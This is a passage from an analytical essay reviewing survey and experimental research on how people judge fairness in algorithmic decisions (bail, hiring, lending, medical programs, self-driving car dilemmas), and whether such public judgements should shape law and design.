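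Each measure resembles a legal test. Demographic parity is like a strict version of the four-fifths rule. But a gap in selection rates is only the first step in a claim of indirect discrimination, because the employer can still justify the practice. An employer who changes results by race to close the gap may commit direct discrimination, as New Haven did.

Equal error rates are the fairness measure closest to the comparison in a direct discrimination claim, because they require two equally harmless defendants, or two equally capable applicants, to have the same chance of a wrong decision whatever their race. However, a court asks why someone treated a particular person worse, and error rates can differ even if nobody considered race. The measure also compares people by what they would later do, which the decision-maker doesn't yet know.

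Equal predictive value resembles the defence that a test is job related, because it requires a score to mean the same thing for both groups. An employer with such a test can still lose if another test would serve as well and exclude fewer people. A program can sometimes achieve equal predictive value only by using a protected characteristic, and in the Los Angeles pension case accuracy did not excuse using one.

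### Which inputs people call fair

In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' bail survey, respondents rated how fair it was for a program called COMPAS to use ten kinds of information that it collects by questionnaire. The percentages below come from the 196 respondents recruited through Mechanical Turk. Where the percentages for an input don't add up to 100, the rest of the 196 gave neutral answers. The other 380 respondents, who resembled the US population more closely, ranked the inputs similarly but agreed with one another less.

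| Input | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Defendant's own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of work and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
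| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

To explain these ratings, the researchers asked respondents about eight properties of each input. The first three were whether it was relevant, reliable and private. The next three were whether the person could change it by choice (volition), whether it caused people to breach bail, and whether using it could create a vicious cycle, for example by jailing people because their friends had been in jail. The last two, which concerned discrimination, were whether using the input would harm legally protected groups and whether membership of such a group could cause the input.

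Relevance affected judgements of fairness the most. Each additional point of relevance on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds that a respondent called an input fair by 2.47, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 71 percent. An additional point for volition would raise it only to 54 percent. Reliability and causing the outcome also made an input seem fairer, while privacy and the risk of a vicious cycle made it seem less fair. The two properties related to discrimination had no clear effect once the model included the other six.

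Respondents mostly rejected the use of neighbourhood safety and friends' arrests. A lawyer looking for indirect discrimination would start with these two inputs because both could be proxies for race, but respondents' reasons seem to have been closer to those Kiviat heard about insurers and lenders. Respondents also disagreed most about whether an input was linked to a protected group, so the survey may have measured that concern poorly.

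A single statistical model that used only the eight properties correctly predicted 88 percent of the Mechanical Turk respondents' judgements. Always guessing "fair" would have been right 57 percent of the time. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues infer that people reason about fairness in much the same way and disagree mainly about the facts, such as whether unsafe neighbourhoods cause crime. If so, better evidence could settle some disputes about fairness.

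That inference is too strong, because the same people rated each input's properties and its fairness. Someone who dislikes a question about school grades may call it irrelevant for that reason, just as Dutch respondents may have called a premium illogical because they disliked it. People in a pilot survey that did not mention fairness rated the properties much the same way, so the fairness question did not distort the ratings. But disliking an input could affect how relevant people rate it even if nobody asks about fairness.

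### Using race or sex to help the disadvantaged group

Most people object to using race and sex as inputs. In another survey, Grgić-Hlača's team asked 100 people whether it was fair to use these traits to predict a defendant's risk. For race, 21 percent thought it was fair, and for sex, 26 percent did. The figures rose to 42 and 55 percent if the trait made predictions more accurate.

Leaving the trait out can harm the group that the omission is supposed to protect. Suppose that 40 of every 100 men with a certain criminal record would reoffend, but only 20 of every 100 women with the same record. If a court sees equal numbers of each, a program that ignores sex will estimate everyone's risk at 30 percent. Judges who detain anyone above 25 percent will jail all the women, although their true risk is 20 percent. If the program considered sex, the judges would release them. Ignoring race can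 have a similar effect. If police arrest black people more readily, a past arrest is weaker evidence of a black defendant's future conduct, and a program that ignores race may overstate his risk.

Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021), in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, surveyed a representative sample of Americans, along with computer scientists and lawyers. Respondents at first strongly preferred programs that ignored race and sex, and often defended this preference in moral terms. Support for using these traits increased substantially after respondents read two paragraphs explaining that leaving them out could put more black or female defendants in jail. The effect was about as large among the computer scientists and lawyers as among the public.

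Hardly any respondents had mentioned outcomes when explaining their preference. But when Nyarko and colleagues made them choose between two reasons for it, a sizeable minority said they worried more about a group being kept down than about people being classified by race. This minority accounted for much of the change. They seem to have treated ignoring race as a rule of thumb for protecting black people, which is closer to the anti-subordination view than to the anti-classification view.

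The experiment shows that the objection is weaker than it sounds, but it does not show what people would think after a full debate. The passage described the downside of leaving the trait out. A man who is jailed while a woman with the same record goes free could reply that he is in jail because he is a man. It would be useful to know how many respondents would change their minds again after hearing that argument.

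US law partly supports him. The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause requires a government to have an "exceedingly persuasive" reason for treating people differently by sex, and an even stronger one for race. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a sentencing court to consider a COMPAS score that used sex, because this made the predictions more accurate. However, it ruled only on whether the procedure was fair to the defendant, not on whether using sex violated equal protection. Nyarko and colleagues' main example of a permitted use of race was university admissions, but the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.

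Judges can also depart from a program's advice, so the program's effect on a group depends partly on the judges. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, report a laboratory experiment in which people made the final decisions with the help of predictions. Predictions that used gender could reduce the average gap between decisions about men and women.

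### Early attempts to find the public's measure

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, investigated which measure of a fair outcome people use. They showed 100 Mechanical Turk workers ten imaginary defendants, with each person's race and sex, whether they reoffended, and what two algorithms had predicted. The two algorithms were always equally accurate overall. Participants chose the one they considered more discriminatory, explained why, and then saw another pair of algorithms, up to 20 times. A statistical procedure picked each new pair to help distinguish between four measures. Another 100 workers did the same task with predictions of skin cancer.

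Demographic parity best matched the choices of 80 percent of participants in the crime task and 73 percent in the cancer task. No other measure was the best match for more than 4 percent. The researchers had expected most people to care about error rates in the crime task and about equal accuracy in the cancer task.

One explanation is that demographic parity is the easiest of these measures to check. A participant only has to count how many people in each group the algorithm predicts will reoffend. To compare false negative rates, she has to pick out those who did reoffend, separate them by group and count how many the algorithm missed. Srivastava and colleagues therefore calculated the differences and showed them on screen to a further 20 participants. Demographic parity still matched the responses of 17 of the 20 in the crime task, but only 9 of 20 in the cancer task. They describe the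 result as unchanged, but that is true only of the crime task, and 20 people are too few to settle whether the explanation is right.

Saxena and colleagues asked participants to rate three ways for a loan officer to divide $50,000 between two applicants: give everything to the one more likely to repay, split it equally, or split it in proportion to their repayment rates. With repayment rates of 70 and 40 percent, the proportional split gives the applicants about $31,800 and $18,200. The first experiment had 200 participants. Two more experiments, with 1,800 participants each, also identified the applicants' race or sex.

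Participants generally preferred the proportional split. They preferred it to the equal split except when the applicants' repayment rates were nearly the same, at 55 and 50 percent. The paper calls this rule "calibrated fairness", but it differs from equal predictive value, which compares groups rather than dividing money between individuals.

The applicants' race and sex also affected the ratings. When one applicant was much more likely to repay, participants thought it fairer to give him all the money than to split it equally, but only if he was black. When he was white, they rated the two options about equally fair. The results for women and men followed the same pattern. Saxena and colleagues take this as support for affirmative action. The evidence is limited because it comes mostly from finding statistically clear differences in one version but not the other, rather than from comparing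 the versions directly.

### What later studies changed

Later research has weakened the case that the public favours any single measure of fairness. Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026), in *Utility on the Brain*, review studies in which people preferred equal error rates to demographic parity, including one on bail and one on choosing job candidates for interview. They then test whether this preference changes when people think about who benefits and who deserves to benefit.

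The 109 participants, who had backgrounds in science and technology, imagined an employment agency that offers coaching to people it expects to find work afterwards. Everyone chose a criterion for comparing black and white job seekers. Half of them first decided which job seekers benefit, for example everyone who gets coaching or only those who then find work. This half also decided whether people who will find work deserve coaching more, because coaching others would waste the agency's money. Their answers determined their criterion.

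| Criterion for comparing the two groups | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that are correct | 35% | 11% |
| Share who get coaching (demographic parity) | 26% | 15% |
| Share who get coaching, among those it would help into work (equal false negative rates) | 31% | 56% |
| Share who get coaching and then find work | 7% | 18% |

Kandul and colleagues conclude that guidance helps people make more informed choices, but the increase from 31 to 56 percent may owe more to how they built the questions. There were three possible answers about benefit and two about desert, and three of the six combinations led to equal false negative rates, so someone answering at random would have arrived there half the time. The researchers could not statistically distinguish the actual answers from random ones. The experiment does show that people's choice of measure depends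 heavily on how they are asked.

Srivastava's participants also had no information about why the groups' results differed. That matters because error rates can differ when groups have different distributions of risk, a problem called infra-marginality. Suppose judges detain everyone with a 70 percent risk of reoffending and release everyone with a 20 percent risk. Half of group A has the higher risk, but only a fifth of group B does. Per 100 people in each group, the judges detain 15 of the 55 who would not reoffend in group A, or 27 percent, and 6 of the 70 in group B, or 9 percent. Group A's false positive rate is about three times group B's, although the judges treated people with the same risk in the same way.

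*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) takes this problem from *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018). The researchers asked 85 people, most of them with technical training, about a program that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". In a typical question, a program trained only on Race A was right 88 percent of the time, and one trained only on Race B was right 78 percent of the time. Participants then rated the fairness of three programs trained on both races. The first was right for 88 percent of each race, the second for 83 percent of each, and the third for 88 percent of Race A and 78 percent of Race B.

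When the separate programs were equally accurate, or participants did not know their accuracy, they preferred a program that was equally accurate for both races. When the separate programs differed in accuracy, participants on average gave the highest rating to the program that kept the difference. They rated it clearly higher than the 83 percent program and somewhat higher than the one that was 88 percent accurate for everyone. The last preference is odd, because the 88 percent program would raise accuracy for patients of Race B by 10 points without lowering it for anyone. Participants may not have believed that such a program was possible. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the original accuracy as a reference point, much as customers use an earlier price.

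The amount of data also mattered. When Race A had both higher accuracy and 3 or 20 times as much data, people had no clear preference for keeping the gap. They seem to have accepted the gap more readily when they thought cancer was harder to detect in one group, and less readily when they thought the developers had collected too little data. Tong and colleagues varied the programs' accuracy, not the patients' underlying risk, so their results do not show whether people would accept the judges' false positive rates of 27 and 9 percent.

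### Algorithms that favour disadvantaged groups

Some scholars want algorithms to go beyond equal treatment and favour groups that have suffered discrimination. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) tested support for this in two experiments with 1,193 Americans, one on job interviews and one on bail. Participants read about an algorithm that, among similar candidates or defendants, favoured members of historically marginalised groups (affirmative), favoured members of privileged groups (discriminatory), or was equally likely to recommend anyone (fair). A fourth set of participants did not learn how the algorithm treated groups. The descriptions did not use the words "affirmative" or "discriminatory" or name any group.

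Participants in both experiments rated the fair version highest, and they rated it well whatever their politics or race. They ranked the affirmative version second and the discriminatory version last for hiring, but rated the two about equally badly for bail decisions.

Participants disagreed about the affirmative version in ways these averages don't show. In hiring, more liberal participants trusted and supported it more, and the most liberal viewed it as favourably as the fair version. Conservatives rated it about the same as the discriminatory version, which fits Kuhn and Osaki's finding that conservatives judged discrimination the same way whichever group it affected. In bail decisions, the split was by race. White participants viewed the affirmative version as negatively as the discriminatory one, while other participants viewed it as positively as the fair one. Fewer than half of those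 other participants were black, so the result doesn't measure black opinion.

Lima and colleagues trace the disagreement to beliefs about who is marginalised. Liberals were more likely to name racial minorities, women and poor people, and in the bail experiment white participants were less likely than others to name racial minorities. They did not test whether changing those beliefs would change people's support. Some participants read two paragraphs saying that hiring or bail decisions had long disadvantaged certain groups, but this did not affect how they rated the algorithms.

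US law is closer to the conservative position. The researchers think the affirmative version would probably be illegal in the United States. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or set different pass marks by race or sex. EU law might allow something similar as positive action.

People may be more willing to correct a disadvantage if the remedy does not sort individuals by group. *Attitudes on past-in-present educational discrimination* (Bunel and Tovar, 2021) described a company in a distant galaxy that selects staff by a neutral process. One group of applicants had missed extra training at school, so none of them would be selected, although they would do the job as well as the others. The recruiter, who was not prejudiced, could postpone the selection for everyone so that this group could catch up, but the delay would cost him a lot of money.

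Of the 788 American respondents, 57 percent thought he should postpone it. The situation resembles Duke Power's tests, so this is some of the best evidence on whether people want a remedy for neutral rules that perpetuate past injustice. Among respondents who read versions without government penalties, support was 64 percent when someone had deliberately disadvantaged the group and 47 percent when nobody had. Whether the group lost income made a smaller difference, about 8 points.

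Even in the unintended case, nearly half wanted the recruiter to act at his own expense. Bunel and Tovar did not ask whether the law should require this. Support was also lower among conservatives and people with high incomes. The sample overrepresented graduates and high earners relative to the US population.

### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in so many ways that their results are hard to compare:

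| Study | What people judged | How the groups appeared | What people favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Which of two algorithms is "more discriminatory" | Race and sex of ten people | Demographic parity |
| Saxena and colleagues | How fair it is to divide a loan in a certain way | Two individuals, some with race or sex | Shares in proportion to repayment |
| Kandul and colleagues, without guidance | Which criterion is most appropriate | Black and white job seekers | No clear favourite |
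| Tong and colleagues | How fair a medical program is | Race A and Race B | Keeping an existing gap in accuracy |
| Lima and colleagues | Fairness, trust, objectivity and support | Marginalised and privileged groups, unnamed | The same chance for similar people |

Some of the conflict comes from the task. A lender can divide money in proportion to merit, but a judge must either release a defendant or detain them. The wording of the question also matters, because asking which algorithm is more discriminatory directs attention to differences between groups. Participants might answer differently if asked which one a court should use.

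Limited numeracy probably explains part of the preference for demographic parity. Kandul's participants had technical backgrounds and answered practice questions about both types of error before choosing, and only 26 percent of those without guidance chose demographic parity. This contrast is only suggestive, because the two experiments differed in almost every other way too. A better test would give the original task to several hundred people and show half of them the differences already calculated.

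People's answers also depend on the stakes. Srivastava and colleagues asked participants to choose among three algorithms, including one that was right for 99 percent of men and 89 percent of women and another that was right for 86 percent of both. More people chose accuracy over equality when the prediction concerned skin cancer than when it concerned flu. This doesn't necessarily mean they cared less about equality, because the equal algorithm was less accurate for women as well as men. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, likewise found that the trade-offs their 777 participants would accept depended on whether the decision concerned medical insurance, hiring, prison or a mortgage.

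Few of these participants had a personal stake in the decisions they judged. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) reports an experiment in which an AI model made decisions about the participants, and those it put at a disadvantage rated it as less fair. People who have been refused a loan may therefore judge a lender's program more harshly than survey respondents do.

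Finally, people's judgements depend on whether they can see which groups gain and lose. Saxena's participants judged the same division of money differently when they knew the applicants' race. Bosri and colleagues avoided the issue by describing a biased program as one that favours brunettes. When Bunel and Tovar set their questions in a fictional galaxy, white and non-white respondents gave similar answers, whereas answers differed by race among participants asked about bail in the United States. Invented groups help researchers learn what people think of a rule in the abstract, but the answers may not reliably predict how the public will react when a real program rejects more black applicants than white ones.

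## Whether public judgements of fairness should count

Anyone who uses surveys about fairness to write rules or design software has to decide how much weight to give the answers. An opinion poll cannot establish a duty without a moral premise linking opinion to duty. Scholars have proposed several such premises: that people's judgements are evidence of what is fair, that people obey laws they agree with, that they have a right to shape the rules they live under, and that feeling unfairly treated is itself a harm.

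### Judgements as evidence

Philosophers usually test a theory of justice against judgements about particular cases. If a theory implied that slavery would be just whenever it made enough other people happy, most would reject the theory, because they are surer that slavery is wrong. John Rawls called the end point of this process reflective equilibrium. A person revises principles that clash with her considered judgements, and gives up judgements that clash with well-supported principles, until nothing needs further revision. The argument for consulting the public builds on this method:

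1. Considered judgements about cases are evidence for or against principles of fairness.
2. A philosopher's own judgements may reflect an unusual upbringing or profession.
3. Surveys can show whether other people share them.
4. Surveys therefore provide evidence about which principles of fairness are correct.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, applied the method to dividing 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith, who want the fruit only for its vitamin F and cannot trade afterwards. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and nothing from an avocado, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from either. Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked 163 people which division would be just, and asked another 122 about a version in which the same numbers represented tastes. In that version, Jones would pay up to $1.00 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith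 would pay up to $0.50 a pound for either.

| Jones gets | Smith gets | Vitamin F (Jones, Smith) | Chosen when the numbers are needs | Chosen when they are tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600 mg, 600 mg | 8% | 9% |
| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 600 mg, 900 mg | 0% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 800 mg, 800 mg | 82% | 28% |
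| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 900 mg, 750 mg | 8% | 24% |
| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 1,200 mg, 600 mg | 2% | 35% |

Utilitarianism favours the last row, which has the largest total. Maximin, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, favours the row with equal vitamins. If Jones gets *x* grapefruit and Smith gets everything else, Jones has 100*x* milligrams and Smith has 1,200 − 50*x*, which are equal when *x* is 8. A large majority of respondents chose the maximin division in the needs version but not in the tastes version. Yaari and Bar-Hillel compared nine rules from economics and philosophy, and all nine prescribe the same division in both versions, so the respondents' judgements count against all of them if such judgements are evidence of what is fair.

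Support for equal vitamins also had a limit. When Smith's body got only 20 milligrams from each fruit, 82 percent of a new group still chose equality, although this cut Jones's share to 4 grapefruit. At 9.1 milligrams, equality would have left Jones with 2 grapefruit, and only 38 percent chose it. Disability law sets a similar limit, since an employer must make reasonable allowances for a worker, but not at any cost.

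James Konow reached a compatible conclusion in *Which Is the Fairest One of All?* (2003), a review in which he compared the main theories of justice with evidence from surveys and experiments. No single principle described people's judgements well. Need, efficiency and desert all mattered, and their weight depended on the context. This finding about what people think bears on what is fair only if their judgements are evidence of what is fair.

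The political philosopher David Miller thinks public judgements of fairness should count. In *Principles of Social Justice* (1999), he argued that philosophers must test theories of justice against popular beliefs, partly because a philosopher who finds that most people disagree with him has reason to doubt his own judgement. Adam Swift, a political theorist who has also worked with survey data, is more sceptical. He holds that popular beliefs can be confused or false, and that philosophers should assess the reasons for them. He thinks public opinion mainly affects what a government can achieve and whether its policies are legitimate.

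The fruit problem supports part of each view. A utilitarian can't ignore the 82 percent, but she may be able to explain it. The problem states that more vitamin is better, but not that the last milligram does as much good as the first. Respondents who assumed that Jones would benefit little from his twelfth grapefruit could have been trying to do the most good. Testing this explanation will take argument and further experiments.

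These judgements may also not have been carefully considered. Most respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University, aged 18 to 23, who had five minutes to answer at the end of an entrance examination. They may have treated the problem as a puzzle with a neat numerical solution. But Yaari and Bar-Hillel got similar answers from relaxed lecture audiences. They also gave a related problem to 44 economists and economics students, who had several weeks to think about it and answered much as the applicants did.

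However, agreement among experts does not rule out a shared error. Kevin Tobia's law-review article *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2022) cites a study of professional judges by Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde. The judges read about a mayor who builds a road without caring about its effect on wildlife. They were more inclined to say that he harmed the environment intentionally when the road would kill animals than when it would disturb them, although his attitude was the same. The difference may reflect how the concept of intention works, or it may be a bias, and a bigger sample of judges would not show which.

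### Compliance

The argument from compliance is that lawmakers have a reason to keep the law close to the public's views of justice, even views they think are mistaken. Police and courts cannot watch everyone, so the law depends mostly on voluntary obedience. If people obey more readily when the law matches their own sense of justice, they will be less willing to obey a law that departs far from it.

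For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the best-known study of obedience to the law, Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone and about half of them again a year later. Those who saw the police and courts as legitimate reported breaking everyday laws less often, and fear of punishment mattered much less than legitimacy did. Their view of the authorities depended heavily on whether officials had listened to them and been even-handed. These findings are a reason for fair procedures, but they give much less support to the idea that the content of the law should follow public opinion.

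Paul Robinson and John Darley argue that criminal law loses moral credibility when it punishes people the community thinks blameless or excuses people the community condemns. Janice Nadler's experiments in *Flouting the Law* (2005) give this some support. Participants who had read about laws they considered unjust said they were more willing to break unrelated laws, though the experiments did not observe actual crimes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scholars have defended matching law to lay views only in limited contexts such as criminal law.

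Anti-discrimination law is a difficult case for the argument that public judgements of fairness should count. Most white Americans disagreed with the Fair Housing Act for years after Congress passed it, and this made the law less effective because many sellers and agents evaded it. But the law survived, and white opinion moved towards it. If Congress had waited for agreement, it would have left black families unprotected for decades.

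The argument also leaves open whose obedience matters. If Congress let employers defer to customers' racial preferences because respondents in Kuhn and Osaki's survey were on average neutral about the practice, the law might gain credibility with some employers but lose it with the applicants they turned away.

People can also break the law without disagreeing with it. Krieger and Fiske (2006) argue in *Behavioral Realism in Employment Discrimination Law* that even people who want to comply are unlikely to do so fully if legal doctrine misdescribes how discrimination happens. A manager who believes in equal treatment may still misjudge applicants because of a stereotype he does not notice. Krieger and Fiske accept that what people do is not necessarily what they should do. They want judges to learn from psychology how bias works, which is different from asking the public whether a biased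 decision is fair.

### A say in the rules

According to a democratic argument, people who cannot easily escape a rule should help to shape it. Surveys record what those people think, so rule-makers should give the results some weight. This argument does not depend on the public having special insight into fairness.

The public's claim to a say is strongest against governments, which can force people to obey. It is weaker against a shop, whose customers are free to leave, but that freedom is limited for something like car insurance, which drivers have to buy.

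Treating a survey as the public's voice is harder to defend. Congress passed Title VII after months of open debate, and voters could remove the members who supported it. A survey respondent spends a few minutes on a question that someone else wrote, hears no opposing case and bears no responsibility for the result. When a survey conflicts with a statute, the democratic argument therefore usually favours the statute. The democratic case for the survey is stronger where no legislature has considered the matter, as with insurers' use of house numbers. Even there, a public consultation or an elected council would be a better way to give the public a say.

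*Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* adds that a law should reflect many voices, not just those of a dominant majority. Averages can hide the majority's dominance. Few of Kuhn and Osaki's respondents were black, so we can learn little from the survey's average about what the people most exposed to racial discrimination in hiring think of it. The argument for giving everyone a say also rests on regarding everyone as an equal, so it cannot easily justify a rule that gives some people a lower status than others.

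### The harm of feeling cheated

A driver who believes her insurer has treated her unfairly may feel insulted or powerless, even if the insurer did nothing wrong. Other people have some reason not to cause such distress. On this argument, a company has a reason to avoid practices that people find unfair, whether or not they are.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell defend a version of this view in *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002). They hold that lawmakers should judge policies only by their effects on people's well-being. If people dislike unfairness, that dislike affects their well-being and so counts, much as a taste for wine or unspoiled countryside does, but Kaplow and Shavell give fairness no other weight.

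Their main argument is a short proof:

1. Suppose a lawmaker gives fairness weight of its own. She then prefers policy A to policy B in some case where everyone is equally well off under both, because A is fairer.
2. Now add a very small benefit for everyone to policy B.
3. If the benefit is small enough, she still prefers A.
4. But everyone would be better off under B with the benefit.

Kaplow and Shavell conclude that anyone who values fairness for its own sake must sometimes choose a policy that is worse for everyone. The only way to avoid this is to let even the smallest benefit override any amount of unfairness, so that fairness matters only when policies are otherwise exactly tied.

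A defender of fairness can accept the proof but deny that it matters much for discrimination, because discrimination benefits some people and harms others. When an employer turns away a black applicant to please his customers, he and the customers gain and the applicant loses. None of the alternatives being considered makes everyone better off, so the proof does not determine what the employer should do.

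The same case is also a problem for the argument from distress. Customers who dislike being served by a black employee feel distress too, and if all distress counts, theirs counts in favour of rejecting the applicant. Kaplow and Shavell are reluctant to exclude any preference in principle, though they point out that satisfying a hostile preference can do harm and that law may change such preferences over time. John Harsanyi, a utilitarian economist, excluded preferences that stem from malice, envy or resentment. His rule excludes the customers' distress, but deciding which distress to ignore requires a moral standard independent of the distress itself.

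Secrecy is another difficulty for the view that personalised pricing harms people only by making them resentful. Most people would think that if charging a shopper more than her neighbour for the same eggs wrongs her at all, it does so even when she never finds out. But if resentment were the only harm, a shop could prevent it by hiding its prices better, and New York's law requiring businesses to disclose personalised pricing would do damage.

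There is little evidence on how much distress such practices cause. In most surveys, respondents judge a store or employer they will never encounter. Erlei's participants did experience a discount that went to others, but they had only a few cents at stake. Being refused a mortgage or a job without explanation probably causes far more distress.

### Which judgements to count

The arguments from evidence and democracy are most plausible when people have thought about a question and know the relevant facts. Many scholars would therefore give weight only to judgements that are informed, stable and impartial. Each requirement only partly corrects a known weakness in public opinion.

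People get used to customary terms, as Herz and Taubinsky's participants did with low offers. A researcher could tell respondents how a custom arose and count only the judgements they still hold. But white Americans may also have come to accept the Fair Housing Act partly because they grew used to it, and few people would discount their acceptance for that reason. Getting used to something can stop people from noticing an injustice, or it can show them that a change they feared was harmless. To tell which has happened, the researcher has to ask whether the custom is just, and the survey was meant to help answer that question.

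People's judgements can also reverse when the same case is described differently. For example, they may call a wage cut unfair but accept a raise that falls short of inflation by the same amount. One remedy is to show people both descriptions and keep only the answers that agree. If someone gives different answers to what she accepts is the same case, at least one of them is wrong, but the inconsistency does not show which. She may also change her second answer to match her first only to appear consistent.

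Information raises a similar problem, since somebody has to choose it, and a one-sided passage like Nyarko's can change many minds.

Prejudice is the most serious weakness, because it can survive all these tests. A person may know the relevant facts, give the same answer however a researcher words the question, have nothing to gain, and still think that black families should live elsewhere. Excluding her judgement requires a principle that condemns it directly. Rawls supplied one, citing the injustice of racial discrimination as an example of a judgement so secure that any acceptable theory must fit it, at least provisionally.

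The drawback of this reply is that if researchers discard every judgement that conflicts with a principle, the remaining judgements cannot independently support it. Surveys then cannot show that racial discrimination is wrong, though no survey is needed to show this. Surveys can be more useful on questions that the principle leaves open, such as how much an employer should spend to accommodate a disabled worker, or whether a car insurer may use a fact with no clear link to driving.

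### Age, sex and self-driving cars

It is not always obvious which questions a principle leaves open. In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), headed by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Among other things, the commission considered crashes in which a car cannot save everyone. Its ninth rule strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features, including age, gender and physical or mental constitution. In August 2017 the government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

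The public appeared to disagree. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions from a website where visitors choose between two outcomes of an unavoidable crash. When choosing between young and elderly characters, visitors spared the young about three times in four (a difference in probability of 0.49). Their preference for women over men was much weaker. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mainly Asian and Islamic countries, and stronger in Latin America.

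Awad and colleagues did not think lawmakers must obey these preferences, but they warned of a strong backlash the first time a self-driving car sacrificed a child. They also argued that people might refuse to buy cars programmed with ethical rules they rejected. This is the compliance argument applied to a market. If the cars are safer than human drivers, more people would die as a result of such a refusal. But the website recorded only choices about imaginary crashes, so it did not test whether people would refuse to buy the cars.

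The best argument for sparing the young is about whole lives. Suppose a car must hit either a child of 10 or a man of 70, and each would otherwise live to 80.

| | Life expectancy of the child | Life expectancy of the man | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car chooses at random | 45 | 75 | 60 |
| The car spares the child | 80 | 70 | 75 |

A person who did not know which of the two she would be should prefer the second rule. Unlike a rule that favours women, it can also treat people alike over a lifetime, as insurance premiums that vary with age can, since everyone who reaches 70 was once 10.

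The commission's best argument is that every person has equal dignity, so the state may not decide whose life is worth more. The commission relied on a 2006 judgment in which the Constitutional Court held that the state would degrade innocent people to mere instruments if it sacrificed them to save others. A member of the commission told the Science Media Center that the court had applied this to passengers on a hijacked aircraft, and that the German constitution also rules out discriminatory laws on traffic dilemmas.

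Yet the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, because it could lower every road user's risk equally before anyone knows who will be in a crash. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. A rule that spares the young fails this test, because a man of 70 already knows that the car would sacrifice him to save someone younger. The reply that he had the same protection as a child doesn't work for anyone who was already old when the rule began.

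Anti-discrimination law settles the matter less clearly for age than for sex. EU law lets employers justify some age limits, such as the one for firefighters in Hesse. But being killed by a car is a far greater loss than being too old to join the fire service, since a rejected applicant can find other work. The commission so had good reason to be stricter than employment law, although the argument from whole lives remains a serious objection to its rule on age.

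### What the website measured

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, criticised the survey's method because visitors to the website had to choose whom to kill and could not ask the car to ignore age or sex. They put simpler questions to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain and gave about half of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. Because that option did not mention killing, they later asked 843 Americans about a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering a feature such as age or sex. The table includes figures that Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, took from the study's supplementary material.

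| | Forced to choose | Chose "treat equally" | Chose to disregard the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young or elderly | 96% spare the young | 77% | 61% |
| Women or men | 88% spare women | 98% | 93% |
| More or fewer people | Nearly 100% spare more | 40% | 18% |

The public and the commission therefore agree almost completely about sex when people are given the option to say so. Most people also agree with the commission about age, but that majority is smaller when the option mentions killing.

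In a published reply, Awad and colleagues observed that one could just as well describe "treat equally" as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. They also reported new data from 585,531 visitors, who had used sliders to show how much each feature should matter and could leave a slider in the middle to express indifference. Most still favoured the young. On social status, the most common answer was equal treatment, although the same visitors had tended to spare high-status characters in the crash scenarios.

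The sliders do not settle the dispute, because each one started at a position that reflected the visitor's earlier choices. Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. They also question what "treat equally" meant to respondents. If it meant choosing at random, the car would kill the larger group about half the time, which almost nobody wants.

In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) separate two ideas that the word "equally" combines. One is impartiality, meaning that the victims' personal features do not influence the choice. The other is a rule for what the car should do, such as choosing at random, alternating or staying on course. In their experiment, impartiality was the main preference, and staying on course was the most attractive rule to combine with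 it. Under that rule, a woman who happened to be in the car's path would die and a man beside the path would live. She would not have had an equal chance of survival, but nobody would have chosen her because she was a woman.

The evidence that the public rejects the German rule is therefore much weaker than it seemed in 2018. A preference for the young that has 96 percent support in one format and 39 percent in another is not a stable judgement, and its supporters would do better to rely on the argument from whole lives than on the number of people who share it. Some researchers have changed their methods, and *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) describes an experiment on group discussion that included an option to treat all lives equally. Others still use the original averages. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far language models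 depart from them on all nine features, including social status. By that measure, a model that values a homeless person and an executive equally is further from human preferences than one that shares the original visitors' bias, even though most visitors rejected that bias when they used the sliders.

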